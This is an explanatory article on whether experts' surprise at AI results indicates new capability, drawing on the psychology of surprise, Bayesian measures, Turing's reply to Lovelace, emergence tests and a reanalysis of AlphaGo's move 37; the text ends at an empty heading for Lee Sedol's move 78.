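# Expert surprise as a measure of new AI capability

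## What expert surprise is and what it is supposed to detect

Expert surprise is a specialist's reaction to an outcome they had thought unlikely. Commentators on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat it as evidence that a program has gained an ability. The program plays a move, proves a theorem or finishes a task, and specialists say they did not expect it. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

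The inference is that if experts did not expect a result, the system that produced it can do something new. This requires a link between what experts believed and what the system can do. Experts' beliefs may be wrong, out of date or firmer than their evidence allows, so a result can surprise them even when the system has gained no new capability. How often that happens is an empirical question, and asking it properly requires some definitions.

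### Surprise as a reaction

Most psychologists trace surprise to a mismatch between what a person believed and what they then observe. Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl (2017), in *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise*, review the evidence for one detailed version of this idea. In this model, people hold organised sets of beliefs, called schemas, about how things go. An unconscious mechanism keeps comparing the schemas in use with incoming information. When the two disagree, the mechanism produces a signal that is stronger for larger disagreements. If the signal passes some threshold, it interrupts what the person is doing, draws attention to the event and becomes conscious as the feeling of surprise. The person then checks that the event really happened, looks for a cause and sometimes revises the schema.

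In the laboratory, how surprised people feel is fairly closely related to how unexpected the event was. In one quiz experiment that Reisenzein and colleagues describe, people rated how certain they were of their answers before seeing the solutions. The unexpectedness of each solution, calculated from those ratings, correlated at 0.78 on average with the surprise that the same person reported afterwards. That is a strong correlation for psychology, but it leaves about two-fifths of the variation in surprise unexplained.

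Surprise differs from novelty. A familiar event can surprise people if it comes at an unexpected moment, and they may find something new unsurprising. In the two experiments of *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, information that conflicted with people's beliefs raised their surprise ratings, while changing how novel the information was had no effect. Information that people rated as more novel was even slightly less surprising to them. Experts may therefore be unsurprised by a new AI ability because it fits what they already thought, while someone who was sure that machines lacked an ability may be astonished by it years after it first appeared.

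Low probability alone does not determine how surprised people are. In 2003 the psychologists Teigen and Keren tested this with a story about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race. Some participants read that all the runners were in a bunch with two laps to go. Others read that Erik was second, behind a single leader and far ahead of the rest. *Making Sense of Surprise*, by Maguire, Maguire and Keane, reports the results. Participants who read about the single leader gave Erik a better chance of winning (37.4% against 14.1%), yet said that a win would surprise them slightly more (4.16 against 3.96 on a 5-point scale). The difference in surprise is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if surprise simply rose as probability fell. Teigen and Keren's explanation was that people react to the contrast between what happened and what they most expected to happen.

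Reisenzein and colleagues report a formula for this idea:

surprise = log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A))

P(A) is the probability that the person gave to the actual outcome, and P(M) is the probability of the outcome that the person thought most likely. *DeepCreativity* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2022), which proposes a way to score the creativity of machine-made work, uses the example of ten equally likely outcomes. Each outcome has a probability of only 10%, but no other outcome is more likely, so the formula gives zero. If the person had instead given 10% to the actual outcome and 90% to another, the formula would give 0.85, close to its maximum of 1.

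So the question that experts had in mind affects how surprised they will be. Suppose one specialist wonders whether a program will beat the champion this year, and another wonders which of ten open problems a program will solve first. Each may have given a 10% probability to what then happened, but the first will be more surprised because a win contrasts sharply with the expected answer, "no", while the second had no favourite.

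Maguire, Maguire and Keane think that contrast is a by-product of the difficulty of fitting an event into what one already understands. In their weather experiment, students put the chance of rain tomorrow at 15% after reading that it rains one day a week, and at 16% after reading that high pressure would bring clear, sunny conditions. Yet rain scored 2.6 out of 7 for surprise after the general statement and 5.2 after the specific forecast. The researchers concede that the contrast account can also explain this result, because only the forecast sets up a definite alternative to rain. In a further experiment, however, mentioning an event that made the unexpected outcome possible lowered surprise.

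It is not settled whether surprise depends on how hard an event is to explain, as the sense-making account holds. In *Understanding Unpredictability*, Gerten concluded from two experiments that surprise depends on unexpectedness, not on ease of explanation, and Reisenzein and colleagues judge the evidence for the sense-making account inconclusive. If explanation does matter, experts' surprise at an AI result would shrink as soon as someone gave a good explanation for it, such as more training data or a larger model, even though the AI's ability had not changed.

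### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Mathematical theories replace the feeling with a number that anyone can compute from an observer's probabilities. There are many ways to do it: Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18. The oldest comes from information theory and is now usually called surprisal. If an observer gave probability p to what happened, then

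surprisal = −log₂ p

with the result in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers on language use the measure a great deal, and Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, cite several studies in which readers spent longer on words with higher surprisal.

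Surprisal depends only on how improbable the event was. Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, set out, depends on how far the event moves the observer's beliefs. The observer spreads belief over a set of hypotheses M. After the data D come in, Bayes' rule turns the earlier belief P(M) into the later belief P(M|D), and the measure is the divergence between the two:

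Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) · log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the data leave every belief where it was, the result is zero. Itti and Baldi call their unit the "wow": a single hypothesis contributes one wow when its probability doubles.

A small example shows how surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ. A machine prints six digits. An observer is 99% sure that it picks each digit at random, and allows a 1% chance that a fault makes it repeat one digit, with all ten digits equally likely. If the machine prints 402718, the surprisal is about 20 bits, because the probability of that exact string was about one in a million. But the observer learns almost nothing, since confidence that the machine works properly only rises from 99% to 100%, a Bayesian surprise of about 0.01 bits. If the machine prints 777777 instead, the surprisal is only about 10 bits, because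 the possible fault makes this string more probable. Yet the observer's belief in a fault jumps from 1% to 99.9%, a Bayesian surprise of about 6.6 bits and a good reason to inspect the machine.

Anyone who wants to use surprise to detect a change in AI systems would therefore prefer Bayesian surprise. There is some evidence that human attention follows it. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that a simple model scored as more surprising than average. That model worked on colour, orientation and motion in small patches of the image, which are very different from a mathematician's views on what programs can prove. As of 2017, Reisenzein and colleagues knew of no study that had compared Bayesian surprise with people's ratings of how surprised they felt.

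Bayesian surprise also has a gap when applied to AI, because it only measures shifts in belief among hypotheses the observer already holds. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, give the example of a brick coming through the window, which is surprising because nobody had considered the possibility. An expert who never considered that a program might do a certain thing likewise has no earlier probability to update. Maguire, Moser and colleagues suggest that people instead react to patterns where their picture of the world implies noise. Thirty coin flips that all come up zero are as improbable as any other particular string of thirty, but the string of zeros has a short description, which makes people doubt that the coin is fair.

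*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) lists "increasing posterior stubbornness" among the weaknesses of Bayesian surprise, meaning that the more data an observer has already absorbed, the less any new observation changes the observer's beliefs. By this measure, an expert with long experience could register less surprise than a newcomer at the same result.

### What surprised the experts, and what it might indicate

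The statement "this surprised the experts" could mean that they were surprised by the content of a result, by the fact that a machine produced it, or by how soon it came. A proof of a theorem that most specialists had believed false would surprise them whoever produced it, as would a Go move that no teacher would recommend. A competent proof by standard methods would not surprise them if it came from a colleague, but it might surprise them greatly if it came from a program. An expert who expected programs to manage a task in fifteen years, and sees them manage it in two, correctly judged that the task was possible but misjudged the pace.

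Surprise at the content of a result is weak evidence about machines, since the problem may have been easier than the field supposed. Surprise that a machine produced the result is direct evidence that a belief about machines was wrong, though that belief may have been years out of date. Surprise at the date comes closest to what people want to detect, because it concerns the speed of progress. A single event can provoke all three. Reisenzein and colleagues give the example of someone who expects a red square and sees a yellow circle, and so is wrong about both colour and shape. Similarly, when an expert calls an AI result "astonishing", a reader cannot tell from the word which expectations failed.

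People also hope to learn different things from the reaction. One thing they may hope to detect is a capability jump, which is a larger increase in what AI systems can do than the earlier trend implied. Often, though, the expert has only just noticed an ability that systems already had, because somebody tried a new way of asking or because the expert had not looked for a while. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) showed 106 online participants a series of facts and found, as one would expect, that people who already knew a fact were far less likely to call it surprising. Surprise indicates when the expert found out about an ability, but to learn when the ability appeared, somebody has to give the same task to earlier systems.

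Safety researchers care most about dangerous novelty, meaning a new ability or behaviour that could cause serious harm and that existing tests were not built to find. A system can acquire such an ability while improving exactly on trend, whereas a large jump in the quality of machine-written verse would be harmless. To identify dangerous novelty, researchers have to assess what harm the behaviour could cause and whether existing tests cover it, and they can't determine either from an expert's surprise.

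### Hits, false alarms and calibration

If expert surprise is a detector, one can judge it like any other, by counting its hits and false alarms. Suppose that specialists look at 200 AI results, of which 10 are real capability jumps. If 8 of the 10 jumps surprise them, the hit rate is 80%. If 19 of the other 190 results also surprise them, the false-alarm rate is 10%. The base rate, the share of real jumps among all the results, is 5%. The hit rate means little by itself, since a person who is surprised by everything scores 100%. Because the base rate is low, most of the surprises (19 of 27) are false alarms, an effect of Bayes' rule that is easy to miss. One cannot calculate any of these rates from a collection of famous surprises, because it omits the false alarms and the jumps that nobody noticed.

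Psychologists have built the same distinction into their experiments. In one standard task, which Modirshanechi and colleagues describe, participants see numbers scattered around an average that occasionally shifts abruptly. The first few numbers after a shift are surprising, and that surprise correctly signals a change. In another task, one of two pictures is rarer than the other. The rarer picture is more surprising each time it appears, even between shifts, when nothing about the task has changed. One family of surprise measures in their taxonomy is meant to separate these situations by estimating the probability that the environment has changed. People want something close to that estimate from expert surprise at AI, but neither the feeling of surprise nor surprisal provides it.

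False alarms also depend on how well calibrated the experts are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten, so even this forecaster will be surprised at a steady rate when nothing in the world has changed. A forecaster who gives the same events 1% will be surprised just as often, but more strongly. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* reports that the more confident people were in a prediction that turned out wrong, the more the outcome surprised them. Strong surprise may therefore come from either a large change in the machine or an overconfident forecaster.

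### What a measuring instrument needs

Expert surprise is a valid measure of new AI capability if it tracks that capability and not other things, such as the expert's confidence, knowledge or way of framing the question. To test this, researchers need a separate measure of capability, such as scores on a fixed set of tasks over several years, to compare with experts' reactions.

A measure should also be repeatable, giving about the same reading each time the same event is measured. Surprise is hard to measure repeatedly in one person. Reisenzein and colleagues report that both felt surprise and its behavioural signs drop greatly when the same unexpected change occurs a second time. An investigator therefore has to compare different experts who knew about the same amount beforehand, instead of testing the same expert twice. Different people can agree on what is surprising, as in the study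 by Chhibber and colleagues, where 10 of 13 participants picked the same item as the most surprising on their list.

Reisenzein and colleagues treat self-report as the best available indicator of surprise, because facial expressions often don't show it. Only about 30% of people showed even part of the classic surprised face in response to highly surprising quiz answers, and facial expression correlated at just 0.46 with what people said they felt. A commentator's raised eyebrows, or the lack of them, are therefore weak evidence of whether the commentator was surprised.

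The hardest requirement to meet is a stable scale, on which equal readings represent equal amounts of new capability across years and fields. Experts revise their beliefs after each surprise, as the theory says they should, so the next advance of the same size surprises them less. Ten years of steady progress could therefore produce great surprise at the start and almost none by the end. Expectations still change when experts record a probability before each result, but the record shows what they expected, so an investigator can tell a smaller advance from a better-prepared expert.

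## What surprise can show in principle

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an AI result is a real capability jump, given that it surprised an expert. This probability depends on the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Nobody has measured these rates for AI as a whole, so the figures below are illustrative, but they show how much each rate matters.

### From a surprise to a probability

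Take again a base rate of 5% and a hit rate of 80%, but with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Among 1,000 AI results, 40 of the 50 jumps surprise the experts, and so do 190 of the other 950 results. That makes 230 surprises, of which 40, or about 17%, come from real jumps. In symbols, where J stands for a jump and S for surprise:

P(J|S) = P(S|J) · P(J) / [P(S|J) · P(J) + P(S|not J) · P(not J)]

= (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

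The surprise more than triples the probability of a jump, but a jump is still unlikely. If the false-alarm rate is 5% instead, only about 48 ordinary results surprise the experts, and the probability of a jump after a surprise rises to about 46%.

The reason is easier to see with odds. Before the experts react, the odds of a jump are 1 to 19. A surprise multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 4 in the first case and 16 in the second. Raising the hit rate can't increase the multiplier nearly as much. Even if the experts never missed a jump, the multiplier would only rise from 4 to 5, and the probability of a jump to 21%. The base rate sets the starting odds. If a fifth of all results were jumps, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and a surprise with a multiplier of 4 would raise the probability of a jump to 50%.

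A second expert's surprise multiplies the odds again, but by the full factor only if the two experts react independently. Specialists in one field read the same papers and tend to share the same mistakes. If both were surprised because they held the same outdated belief, the second reaction adds almost no evidence.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Expert surprise is a weak signal when its false-alarm rate is close to its hit rate, so the public will probably overreact to it then.

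### Other causes of surprise

Things other than a jump in capability can also surprise experts, and these add to the false-alarm rate. There are at least four such causes, and an investigator can check for each.

An expert may be surprised by a result because they had a poor model of the system. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman distinguish what surprises people from what should surprise them. In one example, you come home on your birthday, see your friends' bicycles parked outside and fail to infer that they are waiting for you inside. The party surprises you, but it shouldn't, because you had the evidence. A specialist who has not followed recent AI systems is in much the same position. To check for this, an investigator can ask specialists who work with current systems whether the result surprised them too, and give the same task to earlier systems.

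The result may also have been luck. Morton (2014), in *surprise*, points out that it is not surprising that unlikely things often happen, though a single one can still startle us. If a program tries 100 problems and has a 1% chance of solving each, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. An expert who sees only that success may conclude that the program can now solve such problems. Researchers can check by running it again on similar problems, where it will mostly fail if it was lucky and keep succeeding if it has gained the ability.

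A surprising result may also be an error. The researchers may have scored it wrongly, or the answer may have been in the program's training data (contamination). *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) describes how experimental economists deal with odd results. They first suspect an artefact of the experiment and try new designs to get rid of it. If the pattern persists through many replications with small variations, they accept it as real and try to explain it. For AI, the variations matter more than the repetition, because a program that has memorised an answer will give it every time. Investigators therefore need new problems whose answers could not have been in the training data.

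The last cause is selection. Suppose a journalist asks ten experts about a result and quotes the most astonished one. If each expert has a false-alarm rate of 20% and they react independently, the chance that an ordinary result surprises at least one of them is 89%. A real jump would almost certainly surprise at least one. The multiplier therefore falls from 4 to about 1.1, and the quotation raises the probability of a jump from 5% to less than 6%. Selecting the most striking results out of hundreds causes the same problem. The remedy is to report all the results and all the experts' reactions, including those of experts who weren't surprised.

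### Rare events and surprising ones

Luck raises a further question, because unlikely events happen constantly and most of them surprise nobody. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a "surprise index" to separate rare events from surprising ones. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the index for outcome i is

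Sᵢ = (Σ pⱼ²) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average probability of whatever outcome occurs. The index therefore compares the actual outcome's probability with this expected probability. If a thousand outcomes are equally likely, each is rare, but each has an index of 1 and none is surprising. Cook's other example is the number of legs a randomly chosen person has. Two legs has an index of about 1, and any other number has a far higher index.

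Weaver's index agrees with the contrast formula about the two specialists in the previous section, who each gave a 10% probability to what happened. The index is 0.82/0.10, or about 8, for the specialist who expected the program to lose to the champion, and 1 for the specialist who had no favourite among ten problems.

Baras and Na'aman think that no account of surprise based only on probabilities and expectations can be complete. In their view, a fact surprises people to the extent that it is both unexpected and personally, morally, epistemically or aesthetically significant to them. The exact wind speed outside your window won't surprise you, even though you didn't predict it, because it doesn't matter to you. If Baras and Na'aman are right, the strength of an expert's surprise depends partly on how much the expert cares about the subject. A Go professional, who cares a great deal about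 how people play Go, may react more strongly to a strange move than to an equally improbable result in chemistry. A strong reaction could then mean that the result was very improbable or that it mattered to the expert, and only a probability recorded beforehand can distinguish the two.

### When surprises keep coming from one side

Recorded probabilities also allow a check on the experts themselves. A person who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to move their belief in a known direction. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

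P(H) = P(H|E) · P(E) + P(H|not E) · P(not E)

Today's belief equals the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. In the first example above, a surprise has a 23% chance of happening and would raise the probability of a jump to 17.4%. The other 77% of the time, the lack of surprise would lower it to 1.3%. The weighted average is 5%, the same as the original probability.

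If experts' surprise is evidence for a jump in capability, their lack of surprise must be evidence against one. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of counting both as evidence for the same conclusion with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described in 1631, in which accusers took both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear as proof of guilt. Commentators on AI make the same mistake if they treat astonished experts as a sign of a leap and calm experts as a sign that leaps have become routine. Experts may well have grown used to rapid progress, which would make their calm only weak evidence against a jump, but it still couldn't be evidence for one.

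An expert who expects next year's systems to exceed the forecast should raise the forecast now. If results keep beating the forecasts, the forecasts were too low. A well-calibrated expert can still be surprised more often in one direction than the other. Someone who is 95% sure that programs will fail each of 20 tasks can only be surprised by successes, but if that confidence is well calibrated, only about one task in 20 should produce one. If programs succeed at six, the expert was almost certainly miscalibrated, because the chance of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 3,000.

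This calculation assumes that the 20 outcomes are independent. If one new training method caused all six successes, the expert may have made only one misjudgement. Surprises spread over many years and fields are better evidence of miscalibration, and forecasting records can show how large it is. Even then, the pattern is evidence about the experts, because steady progress would repeatedly surprise people who kept expecting it to stop.

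*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the same principle to test whether people update sensibly, without needing to know what they should have believed. It measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the person's current probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. For example, someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts with a probability of 1/4, so their uncertainty is 3/16. The probability becomes 1/2 or 0 after the first toss and 1 or 0 after the second, when no uncertainty remains. Averaged over the four possible sequences, the movement is also 3/16.

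Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. One bias that can cause this is giving too little weight to the earlier belief, as people do when they ignore a low base rate. But the test mainly detects beliefs that swing back towards 50%. It would miss forecasters who moved from 50% to 75% every time, although that clearly violates Bayes' rule. Counting the surprises in each direction and comparing them with the stated probabilities is a better way to detect one-sided surprise.

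### Why the scale drifts

Experts who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction will, if they respond sensibly, change their forecasts, so a later drop in surprise need not mean that progress has slowed. Suppose that the best AI score on a fixed test rises by 10 points every year. An expert expects no gain in the first year, and after each year moves the expected yearly gain halfway to the actual one. The forecast is too low by 10 points in the first year, then by 5, 2.5 and 1.25. By the fourth year the surprise has nearly vanished, although the score is rising as fast as before.

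If the gain then doubles to 20 points, the forecast is wrong by a little over 10 points. The expert is about as surprised as in the first year, even though the gain is twice as large.

It is reasonable for experts to adapt to surprising results. Baras and Na'aman note that once a fact has surprised you, you come to believe it, so it cannot fittingly surprise you again. Adaptation even helps with detecting jumps, because an expert who follows the trend closely will react mainly to departures from it. But anyone with the earlier scores can calculate the trend residual, the gap between a result and the value that extrapolation would give, without asking an expert. Where no such scores exist, expert surprise is hard to interpret, because experts adapt at different speeds and seldom record what they have come to expect. Adaptation also matters for the "fire alarm" argument in AI safety, which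 concerns whether people will ever agree that a warning has come.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The idea that surprise reveals something about machines is older than AI research. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discusses several versions of this objection to thinking machines, and prefers the one in which a machine can never "take us by surprise". Spelled out, the argument runs:

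1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. People who know what they have ordered know what the result will be.
3. Therefore a machine can never surprise the people who gave the orders.

Turing answers that the conclusion is false, because machines surprised him all the time. This was often because he had not calculated what to expect, or had done so in a hurry, for instance by assuming that two voltages were equal. He traces the argument's mistake to the second premise. Philosophers and mathematicians, he writes, are prone to assume that when a mind learns a fact, it learns all the consequences at the same moment. If that were true, there would be no point in working out consequences.

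The first premise is also open to doubt. Turing quotes Douglas Hartree and agrees with him that Lovelace's words do not rule out a machine that learns. Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her time could learn, but this does not show that no machine ever could.

Turing expected critics to reply that his surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a person or a book. This is a fair defence against a double standard, but it does not show that the machine deserves credit. By Turing's own account, he was surprised because he had calculated carelessly, which again fits the poor-model explanation. His reply refutes the claim that machines can never surprise us, but it does not settle what we should infer when they do.

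Elsewhere in the paper, Turing gives an example that counts against inferring much from surprise alone. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict the next reply from earlier ones. The replies were unpredictable, but the program used only 1,000 units of storage. It had no ability that anyone would care about, so an output has to be good as well as unexpected to count as evidence of ability.

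### The emergence test

Half a century later, researchers in artificial life, who build simulations and robots that behave like living things, made surprise part of a formal test. Many of them called any unexpected behaviour "emergent" and left it at that. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed three conditions for using the word, which also gave the longer version of their paper its title, *Design, Observation, Surprise!*:

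- **Design:** the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, L1.
- **Observation:** the observer knows the design fully, but describes the system's overall behaviour in a different language, L2.
- **Surprise:** the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

They applied the test to four cases. Simulated wasps that place bricks by a fixed table of local rules pass because they build realistic nests. Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells, also passes. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, and switches the color of each cell it visits. After thousands of moves, it starts to build an endless, repeating "highway". A wall-following robot fails because anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can predict its behavior.

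The remaining case is a flock of simulated birds that steer by three simple rules. It clearly passed when its designer first reported it in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues think it may no longer pass, since the technique has become common in computer graphics. This is an example of the scale drifting because the observers have changed, even though the program is the same.

One objection is that a scientific property should not depend on what an observer happens not to know. Ronald and colleagues accept the observer's role and compare their test to Turing's test for intelligence, which also relies on human judgement. Because people are easily surprised, their test considers how hard it is for the observer to connect the behaviour to the design, and gives less weight to a surprise that fades after a little thought. They also suggest that researchers who define emergence as a departure from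 the observer's model should write down their expectations first. Deguet (2007) makes a related point about a definition that replaces the human observer with a detection apparatus. The choice of apparatus is somewhat subjective, but the verdict then depends only on the behaviour.

Requiring the observer to know the design fully excludes much of what people call expert surprise at AI. A Go champion or a mathematician usually knows the subject but not the program. Even AI researchers who know the training method in detail can seldom trace a particular answer back to it. If nobody can trace answers to the training method, almost everything a large model does will meet the surprise condition, including things it has done for years, so the test will not identify new abilities.

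### Surprise in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have asked whether surprising research results are worth more than expected ones. For Morgan, this depends on where the surprise comes from. An economist who builds a mathematical model sets the limits on what it can do, and so can explain even an unexpected result by going back to the assumptions. An experiment on people can also produce what she calls confoundment, a result that is surprising and impossible to explain within existing theory.

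Her example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin ran in 1948. He gave students cards with price limits taken from a model of supply and demand, and let them bargain in pairs. The average price was lower than the theory predicted and the number of sales was higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets tend towards equilibrium. The experiment could confound him only because its rules left the students free to trade at prices other than the predicted one.

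It is unclear which side of Morgan's line AI systems fall on. As with a model, people build them and can in principle trace every calculation. But the builders do not choose the resulting behaviour the way an economist chooses assumptions, and they often cannot explain it.

French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, argue that the line is too sharp. They begin with Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that if a proof surprises you, you have not yet understood it. On that view, deductions surprise us only because our limited minds lose track of long chains of reasoning. French and Murphy reply that Einstein's derivation of E = mc² took only three pages and still surprised people. The physicist Lise Meitner remembered decades later how new and surprising it had seemed in a 1909 lecture. Whether such a result counts as confounding depends on which theory one takes as given. It follows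 from special relativity, but it did not fit the electromagnetic picture of the world that physicists held at the time. In the same way, an AI result may be inexplicable to a specialist in the subject but unremarkable to an engineer who has watched similar systems improve.

French and Murphy prefer the term "productive surprise" for results that disrupt existing ideas and lead to new work. One of their cases is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavy objects fall faster than light ones, a heavy ball tied to a light one should fall faster than the heavy ball alone, because the pair weighs more, but also slower, because the light ball holds it back. This contradiction can be seen without an experiment. Currie (2017) likewise argues in *The Argument from Surprise* that simulations can surprise productively by bringing together separate parts of what we know. French and Murphy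 suggest that surprise can serve as a flag for ideas likely to be fruitful. E = mc² proved fruitful in 1939, when Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain nuclear fission.

Their examples, however, are famous successes and leave out the surprising derivations that led nowhere. They acknowledge that earlier scientists seldom recorded how surprised they were. Surprise may help researchers decide what to look at next, but its false-alarm rate is unknown.

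A footnote in their paper shows that surprise at AI can be quite separate from this kind of value. A referee had suggested that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, was surprising but not disruptive. It could predict many structures accurately, but many commentators pointed out that it did not explain why proteins fold as they do. The surprise was about what a program could do, and it changed little in the theory of protein folding.

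## Single moves that startled experts: AlphaGo and Deep Blue

AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played Move 37 in March 2016 during a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go professional with 18 world titles. DeepMind published a figure for how unlikely the move was, and anyone can now analyze the position with much stronger programs, so we can check how well the experts' surprise indicated new capability. In an older case from chess, a software fault caused a strange move by IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

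### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Points near the edge are the easiest to surround. A stone on the third line from the edge mostly secures territory there, while a stone on the fourth line has more influence towards the centre. In game 2 AlphaGo, playing Black, played move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the right side of the board. This move, called a shoulder hit, is a common way to press a stone down towards the edge, but Go players normally play it on the fourth line. On the fifth line it lets the opponent take the territory underneath, which most professionals thought too generous. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, the European champion Fan Hui says that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

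Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it away, apparently because he thought someone had relayed the move wrongly. According to Quartz's *It's not a human move*, some people watching thought it must be a glitch. Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, at first found the move odd but came to think it beautiful. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, he says he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that it was creative.

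The experts first suspected an error and later praised the move as a masterstroke. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a program with a bug will sometimes play bizarre moves, as will a program that judges positions better than any professional. To tell the two apart, you have to know whether the move was good.

### One in ten thousand

Accounts of move 37 usually add that it had a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's lead researcher gave this figure after looking up the program's own numbers. It came from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves. DeepMind had trained this network on 30 million moves from games between human experts until, as Google's *AlphaGo* reports, it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The figure was therefore an estimate of how likely a human expert was to play move 37, not of how likely AlphaGo was to play it or how good the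 move was.

The estimate is also rougher than it sounds, because the 57% measures only how often the network's top-rated move was the right guess. Moves that the network rated at 1 in 10,000 might actually turn up once in 2,000 positions, or once in 50,000.

AlphaGo played the move anyway because it combined the policy network with a search through possible continuations. At each step, the search tried the move with the highest score on a formula of this kind:

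score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and Q is the average result of the continuations the search has examined after it. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the number of times it has tried all moves from the position, and c is a constant. A move that humans often play starts with a large bonus from P, but the bonus shrinks as n grows, and the choice then depends mainly on Q. A move with a tiny P can still be chosen if its Q is high enough.

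*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that the high Q probably came from AlphaGo's value network, which predicted the winner from the position and had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo also estimated Q by quickly playing games out in a human style, but that method was less likely to give a high rating to a move that humans avoid. The post also points out that chance entered at several stages. A second AlphaGo, trained on the same human games, might never have explored such moves in self-play. Even the AlphaGo that faced Lee might not have tried the move during its search, and it could have played a different move that day and been just as strong.

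The human-move model gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits, which is about as much as 13 heads in a row. But the chance that a player makes some move this improbable is clearly higher than 1 in 10,000, because a Go board offers so many moves. After 36 moves without captures, 325 of the 361 points are still empty. If nearly all of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or slightly less, together they hold up to about 3% of the total. A player who chose moves at random in the model's proportions could then make such a move up to about three times in a 200-move game, in which each player makes 100 moves. The true number may be much lower, since the network may have rated most of those points far below 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo made about 500 moves in the match.

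A very weak program would play rare moves all the time, because most of the 325 points are ones no expert would choose. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says in the Google Arts & Culture piece that a move is creative only if it also works.

### How a stronger program rates the move

KataGo is an open-source Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. Its main developer, an experienced amateur player, has since re-examined the position. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the probability from AlphaGo's model of human moves. The move's surprisal is therefore about 2 bits for KataGo, compared with 13.3 for AlphaGo's model.

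AlphaGo's policy network estimated what a human would play, while KataGo's estimates which move KataGo itself will favour after searching. The 25% probability that KataGo's network gives the move is therefore not evidence that the professionals of 2016 were wrong to call it inhuman.

The developer's other findings cast more doubt on the importance of move 37. KataGo's estimate of who was winning hardly changes over that move and the two or three after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. Move 37 was very good, but if these findings are right, it did not win the game, because AlphaGo would have lost little or nothing by playing a more conventional move. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) still calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The stone may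 well have been useful later, but a stone somewhere else might have been just as useful, and KataGo's estimates take such alternatives into account.

The developer does defend the move for showing a kind of judgement that people thought machines lacked. In 2016 most people thought game programs worked by calculating variations using rules written by humans. Move 37 involves no critical tactics to calculate. A player chooses it because the resulting shapes feel worth having 50 or 100 moves later. So the professionals had good reason to revise their idea of how such a program plays, even though the move itself gained little. According to the developer, later Go programs have produced surprises with a much bigger effect on how professionals play.

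### Lee Sedol's move 78

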